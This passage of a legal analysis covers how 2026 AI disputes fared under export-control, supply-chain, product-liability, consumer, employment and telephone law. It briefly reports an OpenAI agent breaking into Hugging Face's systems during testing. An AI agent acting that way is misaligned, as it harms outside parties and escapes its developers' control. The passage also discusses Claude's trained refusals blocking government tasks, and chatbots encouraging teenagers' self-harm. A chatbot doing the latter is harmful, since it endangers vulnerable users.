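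The table below applies the definitions to a user abroad and to a foreign person in the United States. The entries on access and answers are the likely results under the regulations as of June 2026, because no court has decided these questions.

| Object | Person in Toronto | Canadian citizen in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Export if the file is sent | Deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are object code |
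| The model as software | Export if a copy is sent | Deemed export only if source code or technology is revealed |
| Remote access | Probably not an export | Probably not a deemed export |
| An answer with controlled technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Any other answer | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations |

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on June 15, before the letter became public, but he doubted that remote use is an export. The two opinions are compatible because a narrower letter, covering the weights and a defined class of technical answers, would have had a good chance in court. Anthropic could probably have complied with that letter without switching the models off for everyone.

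### The suit by Legion LegalTech

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also raised the exemption for informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

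Legion would have had a difficult case even with the better reading of "export". Because judicial review of export controls is limited, Legion could not simply argue that Lutnick had given poor reasons or changed the bureau's position without saying so. A judge would also have been reluctant to second-guess the government about a threat from foreign military intelligence. Legion's strongest arguments would probably have been that section 4817 requires a process that Kessler's testimony suggests did not take place, and that remote access is not an export under the regulations.

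Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court ruled on any of this. It could have argued that the dispute was still live, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the requirement, but with access restored it had little reason to pay for more litigation. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

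The form of the government's action helps explain why the question went unanswered. Coinbase kept its platform open throughout the 20 months of the SEC's suit, so it could wait for a judge. Anthropic lost its two strongest products within hours and would have lost sales every day until it won. A company in that position has good reason to settle even if it expects to win, and the agency can then withdraw the letter without defending its interpretation of the law.

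### What Commerce has said since

At the July hearing, Kessler said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, and pointed to the voluntary review framework in the President's June executive order. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

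He did not say that BIS would change its definitions, and as of August 17 it had not. The published regulations still used the 2016 definition of an export, which did not mention remote access, so a second letter sent that day would have raised the same question as the one in June.

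## Worked case: can an AI company be a supply chain risk?

No judge ruled on the export letter of June 2026, but two federal courts have ruled on the Defense Department's decision three months earlier to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. An agency may keep such a supplier's technology out of its contracts on national-security grounds. The department applied the label under two statutes with similar definitions. In August a judge in California held that Anthropic did not meet one definition, and in September the appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision under the other statute.

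### The dispute over two contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

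That fall the department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, the department might treat the company as essential and take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

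Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal determinations under both statutes, and that week the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received the designation as of September 2026.

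Anthropic had to file two suits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 statute to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under the 2010 statute start in a district court.

### The definitions side by side

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
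| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Target | A national security system, at any stage from design to maintenance | Covered information technology, at any stage from design to retirement |
| Effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
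| Notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Before the decision, unless the matter is urgent |
| Other conditions | Necessary for national security, with no less intrusive measure reasonably available | The same |
| Court | District court | D.C. Circuit only |

The 2010 statute covers only risks created by an "adversary," so to use it the government has to explain why it regards a supplier as hostile to the United States. An American company in a contract dispute does not obviously qualify. The 2018 statute covers risks created by "any person," including a loyal contractor.

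"Subvert" and "manipulate" describe what the person might do. In ordinary speech, people who subvert a system are working against it. "Manipulate" is ambiguous, because a trader who manipulates a market is cheating but a doctor who manipulates a stiff joint is not. Congress added "extract data" in 2018, which makes the list a little less uniformly hostile, since many ordinary programs send data back to their makers.

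The difference between "degrade" and "manipulate" in the last part of the definitions matters less for Anthropic, because both lists include "deny" and software that refuses a task arguably denies a function under either statute.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case under the 2010 statute on August 27, 2026, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company was seeking "an operational veto" over the military by insisting on limits stricter than the law's, and that this made it a supply chain risk.

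Lin held that the definition concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She relied on the text and on a 2010 Senate report, according to which Congress was worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

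The government also argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update of Claude if it lost the negotiation. Lin found no evidence for this beyond the company's public criticism and one occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic had done nothing to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart. Lin thought that if a stubborn negotiator could be an adversary, the limits Congress put in the statute would mean nothing. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but said that no amount of deference could make up for the lack of any reason to expect covert sabotage.

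She also found procedural errors. The Secretary has to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six letters to congressional committees. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who is responsible for research and engineering, wrote it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that the security rationale looked like a pretext.

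She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond before acting. She canceled the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government had admitted that no statute authorized the ban. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers. The government could still stop buying from the company by ordinary means.

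### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 statute in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas began by noting that Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written constitution whose principles include balancing helpfulness against harm. He noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

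Anthropic argued that the definition should require ill intent because Congress wrote it to stop hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas disagreed, saying the definition turns on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He relied partly on dictionary definitions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, reports that he took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those meanings, a company that trains a model to refuse a request has manipulated its design so as to deny a function.

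He also held that courts owe the department "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments. The same three judges had been similarly cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

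The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Katsas found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because it supported regulating AI. He found no due-process violation because the department had promptly notified the company and then let it contest the decision. The 2018 statute normally requires advance notice, but an agency head can delay it for an urgent national-security reason.

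At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That concern is reasonable, but it would count equally against every frontier model the department might buy instead. A better argument is that Anthropic deliberately restricts what its model will do. But other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this argument depends largely on whether the department objects to Anthropic's particular restrictions.

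### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent focused entirely on the definition. By CCIA's account, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that is able and willing to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

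The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" only to introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that it knew how to require a bad motive and did not require one for manipulation. Much of the 2018 definition also matches the 2010 one, so the drafters evidently worked from it. Yet they replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and judges usually assume that such changes in wording are meant to change the meaning.

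A practical argument also supports the majority. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who can't rely on a system has a problem whatever the supplier's reasons are. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration.

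The case against the majority is that a dictionary lists a word's possible meanings, and judges must use context to choose among them. Here "manipulate" ends a list that begins with "sabotage." Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's statements about the 2018 law point to different threats. The neutral meaning is very broad, too. Every programmer skillfully arranges a product, and nearly every product is built not to do something. A program that locks after five wrong passwords, or stops working when its license expires, would meet the definition.

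The majority's best reply is that the other conditions would rule out trivial cases, because the Secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure will do. But these are security judgments, and the majority defers to him on those. If the definition is also broad, courts have little left to check. Henderson's reading therefore seems better, though the change from "an adversary" to "any person" makes the question closer than her dissent suggests.

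### Three versions of a restriction

Suppose a company called Halden sells the Pentagon navigation software for 2,000 drones. The software will not fly a drone within three miles of a hospital, and Halden says so in the contract. Lin would find no supply chain risk, because Halden has done nothing covert and is not an adversary. Henderson would agree, because Halden has deceived nobody. Katsas would probably find that Halden had manipulated the design to deny a function, which would let the Secretary exclude the company if he met the other conditions.

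Now suppose a Halden engineer has hidden a command in the software that would ground all 2,000 drones in a war. All three judges would call this a supply chain risk, since both statutes were written to prevent this sort of sabotage.

In a final version of the case, the software will fly the drones anywhere, but the contract forbids flights near hospitals. If the Pentagon flies there anyway, Halden can complain or sue, but the software won't stop the flights. Lin and Henderson would again say no. Katsas's answer is harder to predict, because Halden has not designed the software to refuse any flights.

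This last version is closest to the terms Anthropic and the department were fighting about. Lin found that for the government's own version of Claude, the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, see the department's prompts, or change or shut off a model once the department had it. Katsas relied largely on restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, and treated the contract dispute as a further reason to doubt how Claude would behave. The department objected to contract terms, but the definition fits the trained restrictions better, so the majority's argument shifts from the first to the second.

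The step is defensible because Anthropic trains Claude to respect privacy and political freedom, among other values, so a model might refuse a surveillance task even if the contract allowed it. But the department tests each new model before using it, so it could check for such refusals and reject a model that failed.

### Wording, deference and the record

These courts applied different definitions, so in principle both could be right, whereas the judges in Ripple and Terraform disagreed about how to apply the same one. To see how much the wording matters, suppose each of these courts had applied the other's statute.

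Katsas would have had more trouble with the 2010 statute. His rule that only the company's actions count is hard to apply to the word "adversary", since whether someone is an adversary depends partly on what they are trying to do. Lin would have lost two helpful words under the 2018 statute, "adversary" and "subvert". But "sabotage" and "maliciously" appear in both statutes, and she read the 2010 statute in light of its purpose, so she would probably have agreed with Henderson. Henderson and Katsas disagreed about identical words. The different wording therefore made it possible for the government to win in Washington, but the outcome depended more on whether the judges gave "manipulate" its broadest dictionary meaning or a meaning suggested by the words around it.

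Deference probably influenced the definition less than the opinions suggest. Since *Loper Bright*, courts defer mainly on whether the facts fit a definition. If the definition requires covert sabotage, the department had almost no evidence for a court to defer to. If it requires only that a company build in restrictions that block some tasks, Anthropic admits doing so, and a court has little need to defer.

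Deference mattered more for the statute's other conditions than for the definition. Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered a less intrusive measure. The government argued that not buying Claude would not stop the department's other contractors from using it in their work. This is a fair point, but Michael's memorandum did not mention it, and Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules dealt with subcontractors. A judge who starts by trusting the department's assessment is more likely to accept that no less intrusive measure would work.

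The courts considered much the same events but described them differently. Katsas cited occasions when restrictions had stopped Claude from doing government work. Lin examined one such occasion, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas thought the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department uncertain, while Lin saw a question that the company never acted on.

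The evidence mattered most for the constitutional claims, because retaliation depends on motive. Lin also had more conduct to judge, including the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. Both made the government's actions look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 statute, and a department can more easily present a refusal to buy as an ordinary business decision.

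The courts split over the definition mainly because the judges read the words differently, and the difference between the statutes makes the government's reading easier to defend in Washington. They split over retaliation mainly because of the evidence and how much government conduct each court was reviewing.

### Rehearing and appeal

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The last argument is the weakest, because Lin was interpreting a different statute.

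The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. His evidence is that the court has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The argument about the definition is strong enough to make his prediction reasonable, even though three cases are not many. As of early December, the September ruling appears to stand.

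A rehearing would matter more here than in most cases because no other appeals court can interpret the 2018 definition, so a disagreement between appeals courts can't prompt the Supreme Court to step in.

In the California case, Lin first blocked the designation in March with a preliminary injunction, and the government appealed on April 2 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit case ends, after which the government has 21 days to file a motion on how to proceed. That period has arguably not begun, because the rehearing request is still pending. The appeal concerns the March injunction, which Lin replaced with a final judgment in August. The government had 60 days, until October 26, to appeal that judgment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case, updated on October 29, listed only the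 April appeal.

For now, Anthropic is a supply chain risk under the 2018 statute but not under the 2010 one. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. It can't enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic, so a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force can still use Claude to run its payroll.

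## Worked cases: chatbots under product, consumer and employment law

The export and supply chain disputes were about whether an AI system or its maker belonged to a category named in a federal statute. Most lawsuits over chatbots are about harm to the people who use them, and they rely on older, more general law. Some of that law regulates a category of thing, such as a "product", and applies only if a judge puts the chatbot in that category. The rest regulates conduct or harm. It forbids lying to customers, carelessly injuring people, or rejecting job applicants because of their age.

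Laws about conduct are easier to apply to new technology because the forbidden act stays the same. A company that lies to customers about a chatbot deceives them just as it would by lying about a car. The statement by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, that "No law has an AI exemption" is right about fraud but too simple for a law limited to products, which in effect exempts everything else. Laws about conduct also need some classification, because they have to specify whom they bind and in what setting. A ban on discrimination by employers, for example, requires deciding who is an employer.

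### Is a chatbot a product?

In most states, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, a rule called strict liability. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness, so whether a chatbot is a product matters a good deal to an injured user.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character A.I. is an app for chatting with invented characters, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company's computing power.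 When the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Florida's courts have never defined "product" for product liability claims. The legal treatise they follow only gives examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts elsewhere have generally refused to treat ideas as products. One judge rejected a mother's claim that a video game maker was liable because its game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial judge held that Lyft's app was a product in a case about how the app worked rather than any idea in it. A man struck by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver.

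Conway drew the same line, holding that Character A.I. is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are expression. She also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway treated these as design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them.

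This line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft's app, because a language model's design determines what it writes. A homework chatbot might tell a 14-year-old girl that diet pills are safe. Her parents would be objecting to an idea if they complained about that statement, and to the app's design if they complained that it let her talk to it until 3 a.m. without a break. A complaint that the company trained the chatbot to agree with its users involves both. One reasonable test is whether the parents can describe the defect without disputing any particular idea. Under that test, the complaint about agreement seems to be about design, because the same chatbot would have told another girl that the pills were dangerous if she already thought so.

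Garcia's negligence claim also survived. In Florida, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others, and can control that risk, has a duty to take care. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough by claiming that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app. This claim didn't depend on the app being a product, so if Conway had called it a service, Garcia would have lost strict liability but could still have tried to prove negligence.

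### What has followed Garcia

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury heard her evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so the decision does not bind other judges.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, groups *Garcia* with the litigation over social media addiction, in which a federal judge in California had compared some features of the platforms to physical goods. It treats the *Garcia* ruling as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design to chatbots. This describes the trend fairly, but the trend rests on rulings made before trial.

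OpenAI is still contesting the point in Florida, where it asked a federal court in the fall of 2026 to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information. The second argument is better than the first. If the gunman received accurate facts that he could have found in a library, then under Conway's distinction the complaint is about ideas. The plaintiffs would do better to point to a feature, such as the lack of any mechanism for noticing that a user is planning an attack.

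California may produce the next important rulings. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that one advocacy group and its co-counsel had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI there before adding four more in October. The state's courts have combined many of these cases into a single proceeding, so one judge's ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them.

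### Speech and Section 230

Character Technologies' main defense was that the First Amendment protects what its characters write. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts, in a 2024 social media case, about whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

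FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because people read a chatbot's sentences for their meaning, and if those sentences had no free-speech protection, a state could forbid a chatbot to criticize the governor. But protecting the words would not necessarily defeat a claim about age checks. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the same defense in the Florida State cases, where a victim's widow argues that it doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct.

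Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protects online services, by barring anyone from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. The law therefore protects a website from liability for a customer's defamatory review. Whether it protects a company from liability for its chatbot's answer depends on whether that answer counts as information provided by someone else.

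A developer can say that the model learned from other people's writing and is responding to the user's request. This defense works fairly well when a chatbot quotes a web page, but badly when it composes a new message to a teenager, because the company that trained the model is then at least partly responsible for creating the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, when he said during oral argument in a case about YouTube that AI can generate content that Section 230 would not protect.

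Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so *Garcia* does not settle whether the statute protects chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, wrote in June that courts had rejected the immunity for chatbots, but a trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts. Claims about design may avoid the issue anyway. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the filter, not anyone's post.

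### State attorneys general against OpenAI

State consumer protection laws are the clearest example of laws about conduct. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers the advertising or supply of "any good or service, or any property, whether tangible or intangible", so the state doesn't have to prove whether ChatGPT is a good, a service or property.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts, the first four under the Act. Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, although the company knew or should have known that the chatbot could encourage self-harm. It also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promoted ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm and managing users' health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. The state wants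 penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a court order.

The other six counts are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Two of these require a product, and Florida asserts that ChatGPT is one. But one of its consumer protection counts calls ChatGPT an "online service", because it relies on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which applies to operators of websites and online services. The two labels are compatible, as they were for crypto tokens, because each law has its own definitions. Florida says it is not suing under the federal act, only using it to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair under state law. Avoiding federal claims makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

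On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share the same lawyers and that the complaints share long passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children, but they rely on different statutes. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) lists three for Nebraska: its general consumer protection law, a separate law on deceptive trade practices, and a code on designing online services to suit children's ages. Montana added claims under its privacy law. Later that month, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

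OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. This could help OpenAI oppose an order about its future conduct, but it doesn't excuse earlier statements.

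These suits have an advantage over Garcia's. An advertisement is OpenAI's own statement, so Section 230 doesn't cover it, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The state still has to prove that a reasonable consumer would have been misled, and "safe" is a vague word. A parent might take it to mean that ChatGPT never discusses suicide with a child, or only that OpenAI has taken sensible precautions. More specific statements, such as how the company tests its models, would be easier to prove false.

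The amount at stake depends on another definition, that of a "violation". Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). For a misleading advertisement seen by 50,000 Arkansans, the maximum would be $10,000 if the judge counted the advertisement as one violation, or $500 million if she counted each person who saw it.

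The states are also trying to use consumer law against the risks of frontier development. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 4, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records. Iowa's October suit has a separate count about testing autonomous agents, and Arkansas wants a pause on advanced model testing.

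Consumer law fits these claims less well. Hugging Face was the victim of an intrusion, not a customer OpenAI had misled, and an internal test is not obviously "trade or commerce". The states' best link between the tests and consumer law is that OpenAI told the public its testing was adequate. That statement could justify a penalty, and perhaps an order to correct it, but it gives a judge much less reason to stop the tests.

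### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national version of these laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The agency has applied Section 5 to advertisers' claims for decades and needs no new power to apply it to claims about AI.

In February 2025 the FTC finalized a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. That August the FTC finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general writing, the tool was 53% accurate. Neither case required the FTC to decide how to classify AI tools.

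The FTC has retreated from the broader theory that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. In 2024 it applied that theory to Rytr, which hadn't posted false reviews itself but offered a writing tool that could produce product reviews with details the user had never supplied. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC canceled the resulting order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation in AI. The cancellation suggests that the current FTC will pursue companies for their own false statements more readily than for what customers do with their models.

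It has also opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* mentions the inquiry as a sign that federal enforcement may follow. The agency can demand such information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry is not an accusation.

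The FTC generally can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision ended its usual way of obtaining refunds through the courts. A state that can seek $10,000 per violation has a stronger threat, which probably helps explain why the states, rather than the FTC, are suing OpenAI.

President Trump has tried to use the FTC's power over deception against state regulation. In December 2025 he told the agency to issue a statement explaining when a state law that makes an AI model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The statement would be guidance, which courts don't have to follow, and the FTC Act has no provision expressly overriding state consumer law.

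### Is a screening tool an employer's agent?

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, including when they use software to reject applicants. An employer can be liable for a screening test that unjustifiably excludes older people, even if nobody intended it to. It is less clear whether the law also binds the company that sells the software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through sites that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that it only supplies tools, and that its customers set the criteria and make the decisions.

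The discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent. He alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin distinguished this from selling an employer a spreadsheet, which sorts names only as the employer directs. She also thought that treating software differently from human decision makers could gut the discrimination laws.

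Mobley also argued that Workday was an "employment agency". Lin rejected this because the statutes use the term for businesses that find workers for employers, whereas Workday screened people who had already applied. The same software therefore met one statutory definition but not another.

Lin's reading is persuasive because it looks at the task the employer delegated, but it leaves a difficult middle ground. If an employer tells the software to reject everyone without a nursing license, the employer has made the decision. But if the software ranks 2,000 applicants by how closely they resemble current staff and the employer reads only the top 50 applications, the software has in practice rejected 1,950 people without sending anyone a refusal.

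In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had said that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered, so the group could be very large. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Private suits like this matter more now because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to unintentional discrimination cases.

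### Artificial voices and the telephone law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally bans calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. People can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8 the FCC, which administers the Act, ruled that "artificial" includes AI-generated voices.

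The ruling looks like an easy classification. Congress used the word "artificial", which describes how a voice is made without naming a technique, and a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. Covering one more kind of robocall is also too small a step to trigger the major questions doctrine.

For many years, most courts would have treated an FCC ruling like this as binding. Under federal law, only the appeals courts can decide whether FCC orders are valid, and a company normally has 60 days to challenge one. Trial judges generally concluded that after the deadline they had to accept the agency's interpretation. The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A clinic had sued McKesson, a medical supplier, over unsolicited fax advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the Act doesn't cover faxes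 received through an online service, and the trial judge considered himself bound. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that in an enforcement suit the judge must interpret the statute independently, giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread the word "artificial", even though the deadline for challenging the ruling passed in 2024. That argument is unlikely to work for an ordinary AI robocall, because the statute's text supports the FCC's reading even without deference. It might work in closer cases, such as the software some call centers use to change a live worker's accent as she speaks. A computer partly produces the voice the customer hears, but a person chooses the words and listens to the replies. A judge now has to decide whether that voice is artificial, and judges in different districts may disagree.

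*McLaughlin* also removes some protection from businesses, because a company that relies on a favorable FCC ruling, as McKesson did, can no longer be sure that a trial judge will follow it.

### A search engine in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how a legislature can set a size threshold in advance. It places extra duties on search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold.

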